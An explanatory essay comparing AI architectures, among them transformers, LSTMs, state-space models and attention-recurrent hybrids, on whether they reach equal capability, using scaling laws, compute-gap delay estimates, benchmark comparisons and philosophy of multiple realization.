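# Can different AI architectures reach the same capability, and can we predict which will come first?

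## What does it mean for different AI designs to reach the same capability?

Most of today's advanced AI systems are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict and produce language. They now also write software and carry out research tasks. Most use one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Suppose one company builds a transformer that can do the whole job of a skilled research scientist. Could another company have built an equally capable system with a different architecture, and could anyone have predicted which would come first?

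The answers matter for forecasts because an event that any of several lines of research could cause tends to happen sooner than one that depends on a single line. They also matter for safety research because a method for inspecting or controlling one kind of system may not work on another. But we can't answer either question clearly until we define "equal" and "something else".

### Capability, architecture and design

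Capability here means what a system can do, measured by its performance on stated tasks using stated resources. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, defines the performance part formally, using a range of questions, a range of ways to put them to the model, and a metric that scores the answers. The model has the capability if its average score stays well above a baseline and its performance survives small rewordings. The definition gives each model its own range of prompts, which matters for comparing designs because wording that suits one model can make another look worse than it is. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), a philosophy paper, gives a looser version of the same idea, in which a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

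Two AI systems may perform equally well under one computation budget and very differently under another. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a model can solve them within a given budget: those it has practically no chance of solving, those it sometimes solves, and those it solves reliably. If a model solves a certain problem once in a hundred attempts, then in 300 attempts it will find the answer at least once about 95% of the time, provided something can recognize the right answer. Whether the model "can" solve the problem therefore depends on whether the budget allows 300 attempts.

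An architecture is the structure of a model before any training, meaning which computations it performs and how they connect. The training method is the procedure and objective that set the model's adjustable numbers. Next-word prediction adjusts them to make the actual next word of a text more probable, and reinforcement learning adjusts them to make rewarded outputs more probable. A design is the architecture, training method and data together. Two companies can start from the same architecture and end up with quite different systems because their data differ.

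A paradigm is a group of designs that share an architecture type, a training method and a source of data, such as transformers trained to predict the next word of internet text. A route is a line of research and engineering that ends in a particular design. It is workable if it would reach the capability in question with realistic resources.

### The main families

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. At each word in a text, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant every earlier word is and draws information directly from each in proportion to its relevance. The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. It also took much less time to train, because many of its calculations can run in parallel. However, the computation needed for attention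 grows with the number of pairs of words, so a text twice as long needs about four times as much.

A recurrent model reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The LSTM (1997) is the classic example, and state-space models such as Mamba (2023) are a newer kind. Each new word takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but everything the model will need later has to fit in that memory.

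Hybrid models mix transformer layers with recurrent ones. *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, a survey by Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), gives MiniMax-01 as one example. Every eighth layer in that model uses full attention, and the rest use a mechanism that takes less compute and has a fixed-size memory.

Text-diffusion models start from a text that is all blanks or noise and fill in or correct many positions at once, over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. They learn to do this in training by restoring text with words hidden. The network is usually a transformer, so these models differ from other language models mostly in how they are trained and how they generate text. They therefore count as a different design, but usually not as a different architecture.

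To compare families, researchers rely on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements on a series of models, that predicts how a model's error falls as training computation, model size or data grow. One common form is

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the average error in predicting text, C is the training computation, and E is a floor that more computation does not remove. The numbers a and b describe how efficiently a design turns computation into lower error.

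If two designs differ only in a, the second needs (a₂/a₁)^(1/b) times as much computation to match the first. This ratio, the compute-efficiency gap, is then the same at every scale. A small difference in a can produce a large gap. If b is 0.1, for example, a design whose a is 10% higher needs 2.6 times as much computation. If the second design also has a smaller b, the gap eventually widens as systems grow. If it has a higher floor, it can never reach some of the error levels that the first can, however much computation it uses.

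### "Different" depends on the level of description

David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT, held that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels. The top level states what problem the machine solves and why. The middle level describes the algorithm, or the steps the machine follows, and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level describes the physical implementation.

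Insertion sort and merge sort are two programs that put a list of numbers in order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and places each in its correct position among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the two sorted halves. Both return the same output for every list, so they are the same program at Marr's top level, though they differ one level down. On a list of a million numbers in random order, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. If the definition of capability includes the amount of computation needed, the two programs have the same capability on short lists but very different capabilities on long ones.

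One algorithm can also run on very different hardware. Marr's example is a tic-tac-toe machine built from wooden Tinkertoy pieces, which runs a standard algorithm that people usually programmed on ordinary computers. But the hardware can affect which algorithm people choose. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives the example of the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory and adders will use one algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use another. The transformer's early advantage came partly from how well it suited the available hardware. Older recurrent models have to finish one step before they can start the next, which wastes the capacity of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

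Whether two AI systems are different depends on which level you compare. Two language models from different families solve the same top-level problem, predicting text, but their architectures differ. The procedures they learn in training may or may not differ too, because an architecture limits what a network can learn without fully determining it. Part of the dispute over whether general intelligence has a single core algorithm is about which of these levels to compare.

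Behavior can sometimes show which algorithm a system uses at the middle level. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio wrote two algorithms for judging depth from the images in the left and right eyes, both based on the same theory of the problem. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first and probably uses something like the second.

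### Multiple realization

Philosophers of mind have debated a similar question since the 1960s under the name multiple realization, the idea that one kind of mental state can have many physical bases. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used this idea to argue against the theory that pain is identical to a physical-chemical state of the brain. On that theory, a mammal, a reptile and an octopus in pain must all be in the same physical-chemical state, and so must any extraterrestrial that can feel pain. Because the theory covered every psychological state, a single counterexample would refute it. Hunger might be one, if mammals and octopuses both get hungry but on different physical bases. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists, and proposed that pain is instead a functional state, defined by how it relates to inputs, behavior and other states.

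Putnam conceded that evolution might arrive at the same physical basis for pain everywhere, though he called this an ambitious hypothesis. He noted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and still ended up with nearly identical structures.

Mark Couch later argued instead that these eyes do not do quite the same job, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. They have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had already pointed out the underlying problem that people who argue for multiple realization tend to describe minds in less detail than brains, which makes it easy to find the same mind in different brains. The same mismatch can occur in AI if we say two models have the same capability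 because both pass an exam, but count them as different designs because one has eight more layers.

Lawrence Shapiro turned this worry into a dilemma in 2000. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one count as only one realization of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to pulling corks. But if two devices differ in properties that do matter to the function, Shapiro argued, they are different kinds of thing, and any law that covers both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. In that case, the two devices may not have the same function.

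Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro assumes, without defending it, that a function and the properties that realize it belong to the same object, when the realizing properties may belong to the object's parts. Neural networks seem to fit Gillett's view better, because the capability belongs to the whole model while the attention or memory belongs to its layers. Shapiro also accepts that the same function can have different realizations. For example, he counts a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew as different realizations because they pull the cork by different mechanical principles.

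With Thomas Polger, Shapiro later spelled out a test, summarized in *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA. Two things are different realizations of one kind if they meet four conditions:

- one scheme of classification puts them together;
- another scheme separates them;
- the features that separate them are among those that make them members of the shared kind;
- the difference between them goes beyond ordinary variation within the kind.

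Digital and analog watches pass this test. Two analog watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths fail, and so do a watch and an hourglass, because an hourglass is not enough like a watch. A transformer and a recurrent model with equal scores at equal cost are a good candidate for passing, because they differ in how information from earlier words reaches the current one, and that mechanism is part of what makes each of them able to predict text. Two transformers of different widths fail for the same reason as the two analog watches.

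Polger and Shapiro doubt that artificial intelligence supplies clear cases of multiply realized mental states. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful and consider neural networks the most plausible man-made realizations of sophisticated mental abilities so far. They disagree about whether machines share mental states with humans. Having the same capability is a much weaker requirement, because two AI designs only need to do the stated tasks with the stated resources.

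This also makes Shapiro's dilemma much less of a problem for a forecaster. Marvin Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) points out that two armchairs of identical shape are alike for sitting in but may be quite different if weight, fragility or price matters. Similarly, a company that wants research done can treat two systems as equals if both do the research, but an engineer who has to know how each will behave in untested situations cannot, because different algorithms are most likely to behave differently there.

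### Possible, affordable, built

Saying that another AI design could have reached the same capability can mean that such a design is possible, that it is affordable, or that somebody would have built it.

Some theorems show that a design can, in principle, reach a very wide range of capabilities. McGrath and Russin cite a 1989 theorem that neural networks with several layers can, in principle, approximate any function. Fichtl and colleagues report a proof that, for anything a computer can compute, there is a prompt that makes a transformer of finite size compute it. These theorems don't establish how large the network must be or whether training would find the right settings. Other proofs show what a design cannot do, but only under fixed conditions. A model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy arbitrarily long texts, because a long enough text will exceed its memory. Under standard assumptions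 in complexity theory, a transformer that must answer in a single pass cannot reliably track a situation through an unlimited series of changes, though letting it write out intermediate steps makes it more powerful.

Whether a design is practical depends on how much computation, data, money and time it needs. A lab facing a compute-efficiency gap of two could pay double or wait until chips get cheaper. A gap of ten thousand, roughly the gap between the two sorting programs on a million numbers, would rule a design out for everyone, even if it could reach the capability in principle. We can only learn how large the gaps between real architectures are by measuring them.

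Which designs get built also depends on people's choices. Software, chips and engineers' habits have developed around the transformer, and Fichtl and colleagues note that this makes switching costly. Even an affordable rival might never be tried at full scale, so the transformer's dominance is weak evidence that other designs wouldn't work.

Even the number of different designs people have built depends on the level of description. In October 2025 Fichtl and colleagues found no model in the top ten of a popular public leaderboard that was known to use an alternative architecture. By May 2026 several openly released models that combine full attention with sparse attention, in which each position draws on only some of the others, had ranked as high as the top five for web development and the top twenty for text. Fichtl and colleagues classify these models as hybrids, but under the definition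 used here they are transformers because they have no recurrent layers.

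## Do different architectures perform equally well when trained at scale?

One answer is that architecture hardly matters. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, James Betker (2023) argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that almost any model with enough parameters, or adjustable numbers, ends up behaving the same way if it trains for long enough on the same data. Betker reported that large convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, produced the same images as transformers. Models that generate an image piece by piece likewise produced the same images as diffusion models, which start from noise and gradually remove it. Betker inferred that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that everything else only affects how efficiently the model uses computation to approximate that dataset.

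The post gives an engineer's impression without measurements, and it allows for very large differences in efficiency. If one architecture needs a thousand times as much computation as another to reach the same performance, the two don't have the same capability in the sense used here, which takes computation into account. The comparison with diffusion is also more about the training method than the architecture. This is true even for text-diffusion models, since most of them are transformers too.

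There is good evidence that training data strongly affects performance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At their largest budget, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But the recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, both transformers, so the experiment compared versions of one architecture rather than different architectures. Patel and Han also think the newer recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't show.

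### LSTMs fall further behind as training grows

The LSTM, a recurrent model that predates the transformer, is a harder test for Betker's view. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the two while trying to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first removed individual improvements, such as newer ways to encode the positions of words, from a small transformer. Most of these had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

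Some innovations may save more computation in larger training runs. To test this, the researchers trained three families of models at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each LSTM had a single layer, because two-layer LSTMs did worse at both the smallest and largest sizes tried. The researchers tuned the learning rate the same way for every family. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each model's loss (its average error in predicting text) and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of computation.

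The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. This means that the LSTM has a smaller b in the scaling formula L = E + a / C^b, so the gap in computation keeps widening as systems grow. The modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate. Years of refinement had lowered a but barely changed b, while the switch from LSTM to transformer had raised b.

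Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to larger compute budgets. They estimate that the gap between LSTMs and transformers was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, somewhat above earlier estimates of 60 and of 20 to 50. At 2023 levels, they calculate that switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

That last number is a long extrapolation from very small models, so a slight error in the measured slopes would change it a lot. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap, and they cite SGD, an older method for adjusting a model's parameters, as a precedent. Researchers long considered SGD inherently worse than its successor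 Adam for training transformers, until a study found settings that made the difference very small. The experiment also deliberately used a generic LSTM of the kind available in 2012, so it provides little evidence about recurrent models designed since.

### How long a delay does a compute gap cause?

Suppose one design needs G times as much training computation as another, and the computation in the largest training runs grows g-fold each year. If both designs receive the same resources, the less efficient one reaches a given level of performance later by

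delay = ln G / ln g years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates g at about 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. A 29-fold gap therefore amounts to a delay of about 2.1 years, or 1.9 to 2.4 years across that range.

The delay is short for such a large gap only because companies have been spending much more on training every year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold annually, while AI chip performance per dollar has improved by only 49% a year since 2023. A developer with a flat budget would have to wait 8.4 years for chips to improve enough to close the same 29-fold gap. A less popular design could easily end up in that position, because investors have little reason to multiply its budget every year.

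The formula gives one fixed delay only if the two designs have the same b. Otherwise the delay grows from one milestone to the next. If computation starts at C₀ and grows g-fold each year, then after t years the loss stands above its floor by

a / (C₀ · g^t)^b,

which shrinks by a factor of g^b every year. A design with a smaller b therefore improves more slowly even when its budget grows just as fast. If its b is two-thirds of its rival's, it needs three years to make the progress that its rival makes in two. So the 2.1 years for LSTMs applies only to the loss level where the gap is 29-fold. They would reach harder levels later still.

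### Newer recurrent models and hybrids have caught up

Many newer recurrent models avoid the step-by-step training that slowed LSTMs down. They update their memory in a simpler way, so chips can process the whole text in parallel during training. These models have done much better against transformers than LSTMs did.

One of them, xLSTM, is a direct descendant of the LSTM, and Sepp Hochreiter helped invent both. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss than transformers for the same amount of computation. The researchers include xLSTM's developers, who had more reason to tune it well than Gundlach and colleagues had to tune a 2012-style LSTM. Even so, a recurrent model matching transformers at 7 billion parameters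 is strong evidence that recurrence itself did not cause the 29-fold gap.

In the most careful large comparison, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer with a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. The transformer is Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In three-quarters of its layers, attention covers only a window of nearby text. To make the hybrid, the researchers replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer with a fixed-size memory, and kept full attention in the rest. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same data and settings as Olmo 3.

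The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and matched its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, with 49% fewer. The savings in computation were the same. After a further stage of training on selected data, the hybrid led by modest margins in all five areas tested. It scored 61.2 against 59.8 in mathematics, 32.9 against 32.1 in coding, and 70.9 against 67.3 on multiple-choice science questions.

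To see how the difference changes with size, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes up to 1 billion parameters. They measured each at five amounts of data and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size N and data D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The exponents α and β were statistically indistinguishable across the three architectures, which is very different from the LSTM result. When the researchers fixed both exponents at 0.22, the clearest difference was in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. All else equal, that 13% difference means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid ((94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22)). The full fitted curves imply a ratio that rises from 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion.

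Performance at small sizes did not reliably predict which recurrent layer would do best at larger ones. Averaged over mathematics, coding and question-answering, Mamba-2, a state-space model, slightly outperformed the transformer at sizes up to 190 million parameters but was clearly worse at 1 billion. Pure Gated DeltaNet stayed ahead at every size, but its lead shrank from 6.5% at 60 million parameters to 0.7% at 1 billion. Models of the same nominal size also had somewhat different numbers of parameters, so leads this small are weak evidence that one architecture is better.

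The projected advantage of hybrids at larger sizes is uncertain too. For a training run of 10^22 operations, the fitted curves predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

Converted into delays, the gap between hybrids and transformers is small beside the one between LSTMs and transformers:

| Comparison | Extra computation needed | Delay if computation grows fivefold a year | Delay on a flat budget |
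|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM behind transformer, stricter loss level (Gundlach and colleagues) | 29 times | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| LSTM behind transformer, easier loss level (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9 times | 1.3 years | 5.2 years |
| Transformer behind hybrid, same MMLU score (Merrill and colleagues) | 2.0 times | 5 months | 1.7 years |
| Transformer behind hybrid, same loss on web text (Merrill and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 3 months | 1.1 years |

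Comparisons between released models are less reliable because their makers used different data, but they also show hybrids outperforming purely recurrent models. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon H1, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, and Qwen 3, an 8-billion-parameter transformer. Falcon H1 scored 65.7 in mathematics and 45.3 in coding, close to Qwen 3's 67.2 and 46.2, with less than a third of the training computation. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, trained on about as many tokens as Olmo 3 but scored 33.7 in mathematics and 14.6 in coding, while Olmo 3 scored 54.6 and 30.9.

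### Which architectures do the leading open-weight models use?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show which architectures developers are willing to build at full scale. For years, developers mostly built variations on one architecture. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 still looked to GPT-2, from 2019.

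By late 2026, several prominent open-weight models were hybrids. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of sparse attention, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026). Kimi Delta Attention is closely related to Gated DeltaNet and, unlike standard attention, has a fixed-size memory. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines the same kind of layer with attention. Alibaba's preview of its Qwen4 architecture mixes Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Smaller models are following, such as Ai2's Olmicro, a family of Gated DeltaNet hybrids described in Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026).

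These designs are quite similar. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and both Olmo Hybrid and an earlier model, Kimi Linear, have exactly three. Merrill and colleagues also tried ratios of one to one and seven to one. In their larger models, all three ratios beat the transformer, and three to one gave the most consistent results.

MiniMax has moved in the opposite direction. Its MiniMax-01 model was a hybrid, but SemiAnalysis lists its October 2026 model, M3.1 Flash, with sparse attention in all 60 layers, which makes it a transformer.

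A developer may also choose a hybrid because it is cheaper to run, even if it is no more capable. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for a text of about 32,000 tokens, one full-attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration has to keep 512 mebibytes in memory, compared with about 1 mebibyte for a Gated DeltaNet layer. The difference matters most for models that write long chains of reasoning, because they have to keep everything they have written so far in memory.

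OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architectures of their most capable models, so outsiders can't say whether these are still ordinary transformers. The spread of hybrids among open-weight models shows that several companies think the design is worth switching to, but it doesn't show which architecture the best-performing models use.

### Equal loss can hide unequal abilities

Loss is an average over a large number of predictions, so two models can have the same loss and still be good at different things.

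*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared a transformer, Olmo 3, with Olmo Hybrid one token at a time on prose, computer code and markup. In prose, the hybrid gave the correct next token about 3.9% more probability on average when it was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as "the" or "of". The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated a long string of words from earlier. In a separate test, the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets. The hybrid was better at tracking which of two people had which role or attribute.

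These differences fit the theoretical limits of fixed-size memory on copying and of transformers on tracking changes. Gated DeltaNet, in the version that Olmo Hybrid uses, updates its memory S at each token as follows:

S_new = α · S_old · (I − 2β · k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

Here k is a direction in the memory, a sort of address, and v is the new content the layer stores there. The numbers α and β are both between 0 and 1. α makes old content fade. The bracket multiplies the content already stored along k by 1 − 2β, which ranges from 1 to −1, so the layer can keep that content, erase it or reverse its sign.

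Sign reversal is useful for tasks such as swapping two stored values. A swap leaves the sum of the values unchanged and reverses the sign of their difference, so the layer needs a factor close to −1. The original Gated DeltaNet uses β instead of 2β, so its factor never falls below zero and it can erase stored information but can't reverse its sign.

Merrill and colleagues tested these predictions on small models with short programs:

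- **Tracking changes.** A program repeatedly changes the values of a few variables, and the model has to give a final value. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes grew. The recurrent model and the hybrid stayed almost perfect, but the recurrent model got only about 22% right on the longer programs when it couldn't reverse signs.
- **Recall.** The model has to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The transformer and the hybrid were almost perfect. The recurrent model got 83% right with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would give about 50%.
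- **Both together.** The model has to follow a series of changes to a pointer and then look up the entry it points to. Only the hybrid with sign reversal remained almost perfect at every length.

So the hybrid can do something that neither of its parts can do alone. It's far less clear how much this ability matters for ordinary language. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without sign reversal had nearly the same benchmark scores, and Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear don't use sign reversal. Merrill and colleagues suggest that more expressive architectures learn more from the same data, but they concede that some other feature of Gated DeltaNet may explain why hybrids train more efficiently.

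The limits on recall show up in full-sized models. The RULER benchmark tests how well a model uses information spread through a long text. Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 on texts of about 4,000 tokens, 4.7 at 32,000 and zero at 64,000. Olmo Hybrid, which keeps some attention layers, scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 when both used the same method for extending the length of text they can handle. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8.

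Later training can also change which model is ahead. Merrill and colleagues gave Olmo Hybrid most of the additional training that had turned Olmo 3, a transformer, into an assistant. After training on long chains of reasoning, the hybrid led Olmo 3 by 5.6 points on MMLU but trailed it by 3.4 on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Two further stages trained both models to answer without first reasoning at length, after which the hybrid scored 10.1 on the AIME and Olmo 3 scored 23.5.

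This may be due more to the training recipe and software than to the architecture. Ai2 had developed the recipe for Olmo 3. The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off two speed optimizations in the software that ran it, possibly because small rounding errors build up as a recurrent layer updates its memory. Either way, the hybrid's lower loss did not make it better at math.

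### Which architecture learns a pattern faster depends on the pattern

A model may have trouble learning a solution that its architecture can represent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two artificial tasks. In both, each output depends on only a few positions in the input, and the model has to learn which ones.

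The linear-map task starts with a row of 16 random bits. Each bit of the next row depends on whether three particular positions in the first row contain an odd or even number of ones. These positions differ for each output bit but stay fixed throughout training. In the cellular-automaton task, each cell in a row depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbors, under one of many possible rules. The model has to infer the rule from earlier rows.

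MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed, learned table for combining positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automaton. Baherwani and colleagues think it did worse because it has to learn the same three-cell pattern separately for every position, while attention can learn it once and apply it everywhere. The recurrent models Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

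That last result contrasts with the Olmo experiments, where Gated DeltaNet performed well on real text. The models in this experiment were tiny, with one layer for the linear map and four for the automaton, and predicting real text takes many skills besides finding a few relevant positions. The experiment shows that the ranking of architectures depends on the task, but it doesn't show which ranking would hold for a frontier model.

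The same study shows that luck can look like a difference between architectures. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia, a set of openly available transformers, using ten copies of each size that differed in their random starting values. Some of the smallest copies learned to repeat a string of text, while others of the same size never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten copies of each size learned to do it, but at different points in training. Comparing one run of each architecture on a single skill could therefore mislead, especially with small models. Average loss is a steadier measure because it combines many skills.

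### Do different architectures learn the same things inside?

Models that perform equally well might also resemble each other internally. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that neural networks with different architectures, training data and purposes are converging on a shared way of representing the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside a model. Roughly, two models have similar representations if inputs that produce similar patterns in one also produce similar patterns in the other. If the hypothesis is right, then as models improve, their architecture should matter less to what they learn.

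*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) provides some indirect support. The researchers tested more than 600 vision models, including convolutional networks, recurrent networks and vision transformers, against eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and humans looking at pictures. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the brain's responses from the model's internal activity, then checked its predictions on pictures not used in the fitting.

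Architecture made the most difference when models had little training. CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network inspired by biology, predicted brain activity well after very little training, while vision transformers lagged. With more data and computation, the gaps narrowed until many architectures performed at similar levels, and some vision transformers overtook CORnet-S.

This is close to what Betker described, and it suggests that a built-in structure suited to images partly substitutes for data. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey, similarly reports that scaling vision transformers brings noticeable gains only when they are trained on more than a billion images.

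But two models can predict brain activity equally well without resembling each other, because each may capture a different part of it. The scores also leveled off in every kind of recording, so they can no longer distinguish models that may still differ in other ways.

Even very similar representations wouldn't show that two models use the same procedure, just as two sorting programs can produce identical outputs with different algorithms. To compare procedures, researchers have to intervene in the models' workings or look at where they fail.

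Baherwani and colleagues found the point in the training of Pythia models at which a model first managed a task such as repeating a string, and saved its attention patterns from just after that point. They then inserted patterns from as few as 16 of its attention units into the version from just before it. With no other changes, the earlier version gained most of the ability. Much of the ability to copy in these transformers therefore depends on specific attention patterns. A purely recurrent model has no such patterns, so it has to copy from whatever its fixed-size memory has kept.

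The failures also suggest that the models use different procedures. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, only the recurrent model failed when the list got longer, and only the transformer failed when there were more changes to track. David Marr recommended this kind of evidence for telling algorithms apart. A hybrid may use both procedures. Li and Merrill suggest that its recurrent layers keep track of what a document is about, while its attention layers handle copying and matching brackets.

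## Does general intelligence rest on one algorithm or on many?

The transformers, hybrids and newer recurrent models that perform about equally well are all neural networks, and they learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in similar collections of text. Some researchers think general intelligence has a single core algorithm, and that any system with general intelligence will turn out to use a variant of it. Others think today's models are alike only because most of the field has been exploring similar approaches.

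"General intelligence" has many definitions. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) compares several, defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, and treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an artificial scientist. Both sides of this debate have something similar in mind, a system that can work out how to do things nobody prepared it for.

"One algorithm" can mean the algorithm a system uses to learn from experience or a procedure that the system learns. People who believe general intelligence rests on one algorithm usually mean the learning algorithm. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning algorithm to beat specialized programs at several games, according to the AI news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). But the tricks it learned for chess would not automatically help with another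 game, such as Othello, so it had a different set of skills for each game.

### Two versions of the single-core view

In one version, today's leading AI systems already have the core. They use a transformer trained first to predict text, then with reinforcement learning that lets it practice long tasks where rewards are rare. People who hold this view point out that architecture has mattered much less than data and computation over the past decade. They expect that, in hindsight, everything that works will look like a minor variant of this recipe, though they admit that nobody has precisely defined when one approach is "essentially different" from another.

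Experiments on trained models suggest that architecture matters only up to a point. Modern recurrent models match transformers, although LSTMs fell far behind. But these models shared a training objective and much of their data. If they all run into the same limit, the shared objective or data may be the cause. Comparing them can't show how well a system that learned differently would do.

In the other version, nobody has found the core yet. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models don't have it. Byrnes studies brain-like AI and draws his evidence from the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer part, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes considers it a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Humans went on to invent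 farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design their ancestors had on the savannah, though none of these inventions resembles anything those ancestors did.

The second part of the argument is that the brain's algorithm must be small enough to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so the whole genome holds less than 800 megabytes, including the instructions for the rest of the body. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.

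This is good evidence that a compact algorithm for general intelligence exists, but it doesn't show that there is only one. It also doesn't show that language models lack such an algorithm, since they are compact in the same way. The code that trains a transformer takes up far less than 800 megabytes, and most of the information in the trained model comes from data. A transformer is also uniform, with one kind of layer repeated dozens of times.

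Some of Byrnes's critics doubt that the cortex is the important difference between brains and language models. They think the cortex may build a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does, and that language models lack something like the older brain regions beneath it. If so, AGI might be a language model with some extra parts, and the two versions of the single-core view would be more similar than they seem.

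Byrnes expects the gap to be far larger than that, guessing that a human-level system could train from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. The guess relies on a judgment about which computations the brain performs, and Byrnes doesn't defend it in the essay. If the guess is right, limits on large data centers would do little to stop such a system.

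### The many-designs view

Minsky thought there was no single best way to represent knowledge or solve problems. He believed AI researchers kept looking for one because they wanted to explain intelligence the way physics explains matter, with as few assumptions as possible. He considered biology a better model, because the brain has thousands of specialized subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and thinking depends on getting them to work together. He suggested that when you hear "Mary gave Jack the book", your mind represents it as a visual scene, as a typical sequence of events and as a set of social motives, among other things. If you get stuck using one representation, you can switch to another.

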